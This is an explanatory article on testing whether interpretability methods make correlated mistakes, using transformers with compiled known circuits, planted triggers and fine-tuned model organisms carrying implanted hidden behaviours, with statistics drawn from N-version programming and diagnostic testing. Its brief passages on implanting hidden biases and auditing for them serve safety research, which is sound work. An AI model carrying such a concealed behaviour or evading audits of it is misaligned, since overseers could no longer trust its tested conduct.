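# Measuring whether interpretability methods make the same mistakes, using networks with planted mechanisms

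## Why agreement between interpretability tools needs testing

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but not the computations the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term mechanistic interpretability for work that examines a network's internal parts and intervenes on them to support causal claims. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because two models can score the same on a test while computing their answers differently, and a model can have a hidden behaviour that ordinary testing never triggers.

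The methods researchers use to study a network's internals are indirect, and any of them can mislead. Researchers therefore often run several and treat agreement as confirmation. But agreement is weaker evidence if the methods tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Researchers can test for this using networks with a deliberately planted mechanism, because they already know how that part of the network works.

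### What the methods claim to show

The methods work on activations, the numbers that a network computes at its intermediate stages. Activation patching replaces one activation with the value that the network computed for a different input and measures how much the output changes. Gradient attribution estimates the same kind of effect from the slope of the output with respect to an input or an activation, which takes much less compute than patching every part in turn. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as its sentiment, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, appear to match concepts that a person can name. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores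 for possible next words, to activations from an earlier layer. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take in activations and answer questions about them in plain language.

What each method measures differs from what its users want to know. A successful probe shows that the activations contain a piece of information, but later layers may never use it. The logit lens assumes that an early layer stores information in the format that the last layer expects. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation oracle may reconstruct the model's input text and guess an answer from that. Gradient attribution is a linear approximation to a nonlinear network, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists several known ways the approximation can fail, with activation patching as the standard of comparison. Activation patching can also mislead, because a network may contain redundant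 pathways, so that disabling one part changes nothing when another takes over.

### Why researchers combine them

Because the methods seem to have different weaknesses, one might catch what another misses. For instance, a probe can find a direction in the activations that tracks some concept, and an intervention on that direction can then test whether the model uses it. *Verdict Tier 4*, an undated page from Mechanistic Validity, a project that grades interpretability claims by the strength of their evidence, reserves a high grade, "triangulated", for claims where methods with non-overlapping failure modes converge on the same mechanism. Agreement between two variants of patching does not qualify, because both assume the same causal model of what an intervention does. The page counts it as closer to replication.

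That is a sensible rule, but it leaves the difficult part to judgement. The page's reporting list asks researchers to state each method's assumptions and to report how far the mechanisms found by different methods overlap, but not to count the cases where the methods were wrong together. It is also hard to identify a method's assumptions from published papers. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would support its causal claims. Two human coders also found no such sections in a further audit of 30 papers.

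Combining methods can also raise scores. Entrants in a 2025 competition had to locate circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections (edges) that carry out particular tasks. Mondorf and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averaged the edge scores from three gradient-based methods: edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching each edge, and two variants that average gradients along a path. They then added a slower method that learns which edges to remove, and this combination topped the leaderboard on both measures. Averaging cancels errors that differ between methods but leaves shared errors in place. All three gradient-based methods use related approximations to estimate the same patching effects, so the higher score is not evidence that their remaining errors are independent.

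In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Interpretability methods presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but the range is too wide for that to be a useful estimate.

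There is already reason to suspect that different methods make some of the same mistakes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It collects reports that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery have all produced plausible explanations of untrained, randomly initialised networks. According to the paper, probes and attribution fail because many different explanations fit the same data, while causal methods fail because several pathways may each be sufficient for the same output. The reports come from separate experiments on separate networks, so they show that each family of methods can produce false positives, but not whether two families produce them on the same items.

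Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that users treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. It adds that many of these methods compute different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. By the same reasoning, two methods that share a definition of importance or a baseline input may agree partly for that reason.

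### The software precedent

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Some advocates also proposed saving effort in testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed, without separately checking that it was correct.

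In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, so that a common test would not filter out common faults. All 27 then ran on one million random test cases. A 28th program, called the gold program, had already survived several million tests in an earlier experiment and served as the answer key. A student's program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's.

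Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Calculating from the paper's failure counts, one would expect only about 127 tests with two or more failures if the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, so coincident failures were roughly ten times as common as expected. The paper's test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

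The total hides large differences between pairs of programs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed every one of them. If their failures had been independent, we would expect less than one shared failure. Version 22 failed most often by far, 9,656 times, but it failed alongside version 6 only 15 times, compared with about 11 expected under independence. Programs written by different authors at different universities could still make the same mistakes, and a program's failure rate was a poor guide to whether it shared its failures with a particular other program.

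Some of the shared faults had simple causes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer overlooked one of these two angles. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, all on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson suggested that parts of any problem may be harder for everybody, and that ordinary testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. They doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

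Knight and Leveson acknowledged their experiment's limits. It used one small problem, student programmers, and programs of at most about a thousand lines. Proponents of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that no experiment could justify the independence assumption for ultra-reliable software. Interpretability researchers are better placed in this one respect, because their methods err often and joint errors should therefore be common enough to count.

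### Why an ordinary network will not do

Knight and Leveson criticized two earlier experiments for treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Such a design may never detect an error that both versions make. Comparing interpretability methods on an ordinary network has the same defect, because nobody designed the network's mechanism and so there is no equivalent of the gold program to check the methods against. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the question of whether methods agree with one another as separate from, and arguably more tractable than, the question of whether any of them recovers the truth.

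The nearest substitute is a mechanism that human analysts have worked out by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran circuit-finding algorithms on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Three gradient-based algorithms got a perfect score for recovering the behaviour by patching, but they found only 60 to 67% of the attention heads (the components that move information between words) in the human-derived circuit. Two of the three had exactly the same overlap with it. The algorithms may share a mistake, the analysts may have included heads that matter little, or the model may contain more than one adequate circuit. Nothing about the network itself shows which explanation is right.

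Faithfulness, meaning how closely a proposed circuit run on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour, is not conclusive evidence that the circuit is correct either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) counts pairs of circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out examples. On tasks that humans had analysed, it found hundreds or thousands of such pairs under most settings. Median losses were small, below four percentage points, so this is stronger evidence against treating faithfulness as ground truth than against using it as a rough filter.

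Researchers therefore use planted mechanisms, of which there are three kinds. For one kind, they build a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, around a known circuit, either by compiling the weights from a human-readable program or by constraining training. The correct answer is then a list of the circuit's edges, and researchers score a method by how many of these it finds and how many others it wrongly adds.

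Other researchers plant a trigger or a shortcut in a classifier by altering its training data. Ordinary datasets have no true attributions to compare against, so *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) modifies datasets to create some. The answer key is then the set of input features that should matter. However, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that the trained model may not rely on the features that determine the label in the data. If a watermark predicts the label but the network ignores it, a method that does not highlight the watermark has made no mistake.

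Researchers can create a model organism by fine-tuning a language model to implant a whole behaviour, then test whether an investigator using a given tool can name it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained models with biases in clinical reasoning, including one towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. The answer key in this case describes what the model does, not which components do it. Researchers can therefore use it to find tools that miss the behaviour, but not to grade a circuit diagram.

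### What researchers have measured so far

Published evaluations mostly score each method separately. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding and related methods, tabulates results by method, including on InterpBench, a set of networks with known circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) does the same for the competition entries. Wang and colleagues report correlations between a model's condition and a tool's success, but not between tools. Across 19 organisms, the logit lens did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Damage to a model could therefore cause several tools to fail on it, but this correlation does not measure whether they do.

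The closest thing to joint-error data comes from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which gives the number of missed and spurious edges for three methods on each of 16 InterpBench cases. Misses made up 72% of errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG (one of EAP's path-averaging variants) and 81% for CircuitLasso, the paper's own method. Since all three mostly miss edges, they may make the same mistakes, but the counts don't show whether they miss the same edges. The paper mentions three cases in which CircuitLasso missed edges that EAP-IG recovered, so at least some of their misses differ.

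Five differently worded searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most of this work appears, found no table of error correlations between interpretability methods on networks with planted mechanisms. Such a table may exist elsewhere, or the searches may have missed it because it is described differently. Some of the data needed to make one is public. *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of language models with implanted hidden behaviours, includes results for every auditing tool on every model, so anyone can count the models on which two tools both did badly.

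## Calculating how far two methods' mistakes coincide

Two auditing tools that each fail on half of 20 models will both fail on about five of them by chance if their errors are independent. A count of joint failures therefore means little until we compare it with the number expected from the tools' separate error rates.

### Putting the methods on the same items

An item is the smallest thing a method can get right or wrong, such as an edge or an input feature. A model organism usually has only one item, its hidden behaviour. Every method in the comparison has to produce a result for every item. If one method scores attention heads and another scores edges, the researcher has to convert the edge results to heads, the coarser unit, for example by counting a head whenever the second method reports any of its edges.

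The methods also need the same prompts and the same output measure, because differences in choices like these could be enough to make them disagree. Activation patching results, for example, depend on which prompts supply the replacement activations and which number summarises the change in output. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) swapped some internal activations between inputs in a small classifier of handwritten digits and in several simplified versions of it, then checked whether the original and the simplified version still gave the same answer. Several simplified versions matched the original more than 90% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, but none did when the chance was 50%. At 50%, the same explanation scored 0.67 on one output measure and 0.58 on another.

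*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists five choices that distinguish methods for scoring input features, including the reference input against which a method measures a feature's contribution and how it defines a feature's absence. One common definition replaces absent features with their reference values, while another averages the model's output over inputs that share the remaining features. The two definitions give the same values only when the features are statistically independent. Researchers should therefore use the same reference for both methods where they can, but leave each method's way of estimating unchanged, because differences in estimation are the reason for using two methods.

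Most methods give every item a score, so the evaluator has to decide how many items count as reported. If method A reports 300 edges and method B reports 50, A will have few misses and B many, and any measure of overlap will partly reflect the difference in how many edges they report. A simple remedy is to take the same number of top-scoring edges from each method. If that number equals the number of planted edges, each method has exactly as many false positives as misses, which makes the results easy to check. If a method returns a fixed set of edges without scores, the size of that set can serve as the cut-off for the others. Repeating the calculation at several cut-offs is useful because two methods may share their highest-scoring mistakes but few of the rest. For model organisms, the equivalent is to allow every tool the same number of guesses.

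The results go in a table with one row per item and one column per method, and each cell records whether the method was right. Planted and absent items need separate tables because misses and false positives have different consequences and can have different causes. For example, two methods might miss the same planted edges because backup pathways in the network hide them, while their false positives come from unrelated noise.

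### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that a set of networks has 100 planted edges in its circuits. Method A misses 30 of them and method B misses 40. If their misses were independent, we would expect both methods to miss the same 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 edges. If both actually miss 24, there are 12 excess joint misses, and the total is twice what chance predicts.

Each method also reports 50 of the 1,000 absent edges. Independence predicts 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 shared false positives, and the two methods share 25. (These thresholds match the methods on false positives, which requires an answer key. A reports 120 edges in total and B reports 110.)

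The excess depends on how many items there are, so a rescaled measure helps. Let a and b be the shares of items on which A and B err, and let j be the share on which both err. The covariance of the errors is j − ab, and the phi coefficient divides it by the spread of each method's errors:

φ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no data. It is zero when the errors are independent and one when the methods err on exactly the same items.

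| | Planted edges (100) | Absent edges (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| A errs | 30 | 50 |
| B errs | 40 | 50 |
| Both err | 24 | 25 |
| Both err, if independent | 12 | 2.5 |
| Covariance | 0.12 | 0.0225 |
| Phi | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Largest phi possible at these error rates | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last row shows why thresholds matter. Phi can reach one only if both methods make the same number of errors. If A missed 10 edges and B missed 60, including all 10 that A missed, phi would be only 0.27.

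B misses 40% of planted edges overall but 80% of the edges that A misses (24 of 30), so it is a weaker check on A than its overall miss rate suggests. If the two methods' misses were independent, we would expect B to recover 18 of A's 30 misses, but it recovers six.

The effect on edges that both methods report is just as large. Both report 54 of the planted edges and 25 of the absent ones, so 68% of the edges they agree on are real (54 of 79). If their errors were independent, they would agree on 42 real edges and 2.5 false ones, and 94% of those edges would be real. Of the edges that A reports, 58% are real (70 of 120), so B's agreement raises the percentage by 10 points, compared with 36 if the errors were independent.

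Shared false positives cause all of this loss. If the methods shared their misses but not their false positives, the edges they agree on would be real about 96% of the time. This is slightly more often than under full independence, because methods that miss the same edges also find the same edges. Shared misses instead increase the number of planted edges that neither method reports, which is 24 here. Someone deciding whether to trust the edges in a proposed circuit should therefore look first at the correlation of false positives, or at the correlation of misses if the concern is an overlooked mechanism.

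Pooling the two tables would hide this, and it would also make independent errors look related. If two methods had the error rates above and made independent errors, their lists of reported edges would still have a correlation of 0.32 across all 1,100 candidates, because both lists contain many of the real edges.

The choice of candidate edges also affects these measures. Suppose the researcher adds 9,000 edges so implausible that neither method ever reports them. The two methods still share 25 false positives, but the number expected by chance falls to 0.25, so the ratio of observed to expected rises from 10 to 100. Phi barely changes, from 0.47 to 0.50. A ratio reported without phi can therefore look alarming because of how the researcher drew up the list. If the extra 9,000 edges instead produced false positives at the same rate as the first 1,000, the two methods would agree on 250 false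 edges, and only 18% of agreed edges would be real. Large networks have many more edges outside any one circuit than inside it, so the share of agreed edges that are real in a small test network does not carry over directly to them.

### Error correlation when the truth is unknown

Medical statisticians have studied the same calculation for pairs of diagnostic tests. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, use a formulation that they credit to Vacek (1985), with one covariance among people who have the disease and another among people who do not. In terms of interpretability methods, let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of planted items that each method finds, and let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of absent items that each wrongly reports. Then:

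P(both report | planted) = s₁s₂ + c

P(both report | absent) = f₁f₂ + d

Here c and d are the two covariances conditional on the truth. In the example, s₁s₂ + c is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.54, and f₁f₂ + d is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.0225 = 0.025. With N planted and M absent items, the share of agreed items that are real is N(s₁s₂ + c) / [N(s₁s₂ + c) + M(f₁f₂ + d)]. Dendukuri and Joseph also give an upper limit for c, min(s₁, s₂) − s₁s₂. That limit is 0.18 in the example, so the observed 0.12 is two thirds of the maximum for these error rates.

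Dendukuri and Joseph had a harder problem, because they had no known correct answers to check against. They reanalysed tests for a parasitic worm, Strongyloides, among 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada. Examining stool under a microscope found the parasite in 40 people, and a blood test was positive for 125, so the infection rate could be 25% or 77% depending on which test one believes. Two yes-or-no tests give only three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns even before counting the covariances: the infection rate and two error rates for each test. They therefore had to use clinicians' prior estimates, which they point out would still influence the results even with an infinite sample.

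Without an answer key, shared errors can also make a better method look worse. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied what happens when analysts infer error rates from several tests and wrongly assume that the tests err independently. Two observers who share mistakes then appear more accurate than they are, and a third who disagrees with them appears less accurate. Similarly, if three interpretability methods were compared on an ordinary network, two related gradient methods could make a better third method appear less accurate. On a network with a planted mechanism, the correct answer is known, so c and d can be counted directly.

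### How difficulty alone produces joint errors

Methods with nothing in common can still miss the same edges if some edges are hard for any method to find. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled the same effect in N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and defined the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the share of those programs that fail on x.

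Now draw two programs independently from this population. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x). Because the draws are independent, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the joint failure rate over all inputs, we average θ(x)² over the inputs that users supply. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

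The squared mean is the joint failure rate if failures are assumed independent. The variance cannot be negative, so it can only add to that rate, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected under independence.

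The gap between the actual rate of joint failure and the rate predicted by independence can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example with five inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On each of the other four, a random program fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. A random program fails 0.58% of the time overall, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often. When one program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the other program is more likely to fail too. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) makes the same point with two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, and the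 other pump faces the same conditions.

In this model every program comes from the same population, so there is only one difficulty function. Interpretability methods work in different ways, and what is hard for a gradient method may be easy for a probe. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A for one and θ_B for the other. On a given input the two programs still fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives:

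P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If A tends to fail on cases where B tends to succeed, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Differences in difficulty between edges are enough to reproduce the 100-edge example exactly. Suppose 50 of the planted edges are easy and neither method ever misses them. On the 50 hard ones, A misses 60% and B misses 80%, and they err independently on each edge. Then A misses 30, B misses 40, and both miss 50 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24. Similarly, if 100 of the absent edges are confusing, and each method independently reports half of those and none of the rest, each has 50 false positives and they share 25. So a phi of 0.53 does not by itself show that two methods work alike, since it may arise only because the same edges are hard for both.

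*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016), a study of diagnostic tests, reports in its abstract that the covariance between two tests is largest when a hidden factor has just two values, as in this sort of split, and affects both tests very strongly. Where a researcher can guess such a factor in advance, such as whether an edge has a backup pathway, it makes sense to compute phi separately within each group. In the example, phi within the hard group is zero. Testing whether a suspected factor is the cause requires experiments that change it.

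The cause of the 24 joint misses may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to trust agreement, because both methods miss those edges either way, but it does matter for deciding what to do next. Replacing B with another method helps if the two share a flawed assumption, but it helps much less if the edges are hard for every available method.

Both models describe averages over a population of programs, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn against applying them to one particular pair. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may never fail on the same input, and that this would no more refute the model than two heads in a row would show that a coin is biased. Researchers also don't draw interpretability methods at random from a large population. The models show why independence is a poor default assumption, but a researcher still has to count the mistakes that any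 specific pair of methods shares.

It is also unclear how often the covariance is negative in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from a second experiment, in which researchers seeded errors into programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

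They add that the best pair may be neither the pair with the least correlated errors nor the two methods that are best individually. In the running example, B misses 40 planted edges and shares 24 of those misses with A. A method C that missed 55 edges, independently of A, would share only about 16 misses with A. If C missed 90 edges, still independently of A, it would share 27, more than B does.

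### Three or more methods

With several methods, people often want one number for how much evidence they amount to. Suppose that n methods each give a numerical estimate of the same quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If the errors were independent, the average of m methods would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of methods:

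m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, m equals n, and when ρ is 1, m equals 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred methods are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an example from forecasting. It compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1.3. The study cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

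This formula describes the variance of an average, so it fits the averaging of edge scores, provided that the researcher first puts the methods' scores on a common scale. Even then, it leaves out any bias that all the methods have in the same direction on every item, because correlation measures only how errors vary together. The formula can mislead when applied to yes-or-no verdicts. In the worked example, the false positives have a phi of 0.47, which makes the two methods equivalent to about 1.36 independent methods. Raising the 5% false-positive rate to the power 1.36 suggests that 1.7% of absent edges are shared false positives, but the true figure is 2.5%.

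Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often three methods fail together. Suppose three methods each miss half of the planted edges, and every pair has a phi of zero. The share of edges that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to a quarter. For a related reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together, since the tendency to fail together probably varies from input to input. With three or more methods, it is safest to count the items that all of them miss.

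The same caution applies to majority voting. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, if more than half of the population of programs would fail on an input, adding programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. Even where voting helps, assuming independent errors can overstate the benefit. In one hypothetical population with an average failure rate of two in 10,000, five programs would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion if errors were independent. When difficulty varies across inputs as Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes 17 programs.

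*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example with real data. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 language models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In interpretability, the equivalent of a question that few models answer correctly is an edge that only one method finds. In the worked example, A and B together find 76 of the 100 planted edges, but accepting every edge that either reports also means accepting 75 false ones.

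### Measures for items with many wrong answers

Recent research on language models has produced further measures of shared error, mostly for multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. They did not use overall agreement as the measure because accurate models agree on many questions by being right. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

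This measure is useless for edges, because the only way to be wrong about a real edge is to miss it. It becomes useful for hidden behaviours, because an investigator who misses the implanted behaviour may report a different one. For example, two tools might both miss an implanted bias in clinical reasoning and both report a flattery problem that doesn't exist. Someone who saw only that the tools agreed would think the flattery was real.

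The choice of baseline is harder in that setting. Some wrong answers are common across models, so a baseline of uniform guessing makes almost any pair look related. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates, for each question, how often wrong answers from the other models match each other. Its baseline is this rate multiplied by the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. It compares this baseline with the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one model is wrong.

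Leaving out the items that both methods get right is useful for circuits because adding thousands of implausible edges to the candidate list does not change the result. In the worked example, the measure is 24/46, or 0.52, for the misses, compared with 0.21 under independence. For the false positives it is 25/75, or 0.33, compared with 0.03 under independence.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after allowing for shared developers and, on the leaderboard with the data for it, shared architectures. Littlewood thought that the fraction of failures with a common cause in engineered systems might similarly grow as the components improve, though he saw little hard evidence either way. Reliability engineers often assume that this fraction is fixed. If interpretability methods behave like this, improving each of them could make their agreement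 less informative about the errors that remain, and researchers would have to measure the correlation again for each new generation of methods.

### Sampling error and chance-level controls

Planted edges from the same network are not independent observations. They share the network's weights, its training run and the prompts used to study it, so a peculiarity of one network can produce many joint errors at once. A table with 100 planted edges would be adequate if the edges were independent. Under that assumption, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.70 around the phi of 0.53.

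The remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole networks. If there are ten networks, the researcher draws ten at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recomputes the whole table using every edge of the drawn networks, and records phi and the share of agreed edges that are real. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values for each measure is a rough confidence interval. Where several networks come from the same compiled program or training recipe, the researcher should resample programs or recipes instead.

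Suppose, for example, that the 100 planted edges come from ten networks with ten edges each, and that all 24 joint misses occur in three of the networks, eight in each. Resampling edges gives an interval of roughly 16 to 32 joint misses. Resampling networks gives an interval from zero to 48, because some draws leave out all three of those networks and others include them a total of six times. With so few networks, even the second interval is rough, but it reflects the uncertainty more fairly.

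The shortage of cases is worse with model organisms, since each usually contributes only one. If two tools' errors are unrelated, the phi calculated from n cases typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. With 16 cases that is 0.25, so phi would be above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in 20 by chance. Estimating a phi near zero to within 0.1 takes nearly 400 independent cases. Most collections of model organisms are far smaller, so they can reveal strong error correlations but cannot establish that two tools' errors are independent.

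Running more prompts does not solve this problem. Asiaee's paper gives confidence intervals for scores such as the effect of patching a component, and they remain valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early. It also recommends scoring two explanations on the same sampled inputs and interventions, because the difference between their scores then usually varies less than it would with separate samples. These intervals reduce the uncertainty about one network but don't show how another network would behave.

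Several controls show what the calculation returns when there is nothing to find:

- Replace method B with a random ranking of the edges, cut off at the same number. Phi should be close to zero for both misses and false positives, and if it is not, there is probably a fault in how the researcher listed or matched the items.
- Shuffle B's misses among the planted edges of each network, keeping the number per network fixed, and count the joint misses that remain. Do the same for false positives among the absent edges. If the shuffled tables have nearly as many joint errors as the real one, the excess comes from whole networks being hard, not from particular edges.
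- Run A twice, on two separate samples of prompts, and calculate phi between its own errors. This shows how high phi goes for a method compared with itself, and a pair that comes close to that value is hardly two methods.

A study of ten methods has 45 pairs, and about two of them will look significantly correlated at the 5% level even if all the methods are independent. Asiaee suggests the simplest correction, dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, this lowers the threshold to about 0.1%, and with a few dozen networks only very strong correlations will pass. It is therefore better to decide beforehand which pairs matter, such as two methods that a researcher intends to cite as confirming each other, and to report the rest as exploratory.

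## Building transformers whose circuits are known

The calculations in the previous section assume that the answer key is right. A mistake in the key affects every method, so it can make unrelated methods appear to share errors. Suppose the key lists 100 edges, but the network does not use ten of them. Two methods correctly leave out those ten, and each independently misses 18 of the 90 real edges. Scored against the key, each has 28 misses, and they share about 14, compared with about eight expected by chance. Phi is 0.29, although the methods' real mistakes are independent.

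### From a program to weights

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions. MLP layers, small feed-forward networks, transform the information at each position separately.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match a transformer's MLP layers and attention heads. Elementwise operations change the value at each position, as an MLP layer does. The `select` operation compares positions and returns a table of true and false values that shows which positions each position should read from. The `aggregate` operation averages a value over the selected positions, so a `select` and an `aggregate` together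 act as one attention head. For example, if each letter in "hey" selects all earlier positions, the "h" selects nothing, the "e" selects the "h", and the "y" selects the "h" and the "e". If the letters have the values 1, 2 and 3, averaging over these selections gives 0, 1 and 1.5.

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. The paper's main example is a three-line program that calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

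| Line of the program | Part of the network | Result for the input "x a c x" |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | First MLP layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Attention pattern of the head in the second attention layer | Each position selects itself and everything before it |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Output of the same head | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

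The compiled network has two attention layers and two MLP layers, because Tracr's layers alternate and always begin with attention. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

This structure gives us the answer key. With the input and output as one node each, the network has six nodes and 15 possible forward edges. Four edges belong to the circuit: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the second head, from the input to the second head (which needs the positions), and from the second head to the output. The other 11 are absent edges, so the only error a method can make on them is a false positive.

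A program that counts earlier occurrences needs one more trick, because a head can only average. RASP's `selector_width` operation returns the number of selected positions, w. To implement it, Tracr puts a start marker before every input, and the head attends equally to the marker and the w selected positions. The head takes the value 1 from the marker and 0 from everything else, so it outputs 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer inverts this to recover w. For example, if a token has occurred three times, the head outputs 1/4 and the MLP layer turns that into 3. The marker also gives the head a position to attend to when the program selects nothing, since attention weights must add up to one.

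Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable might take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. MLP blocks for categories work as lookup tables, and those for numbers approximate a function piece by piece.
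4. It assigns the blocks to layers.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

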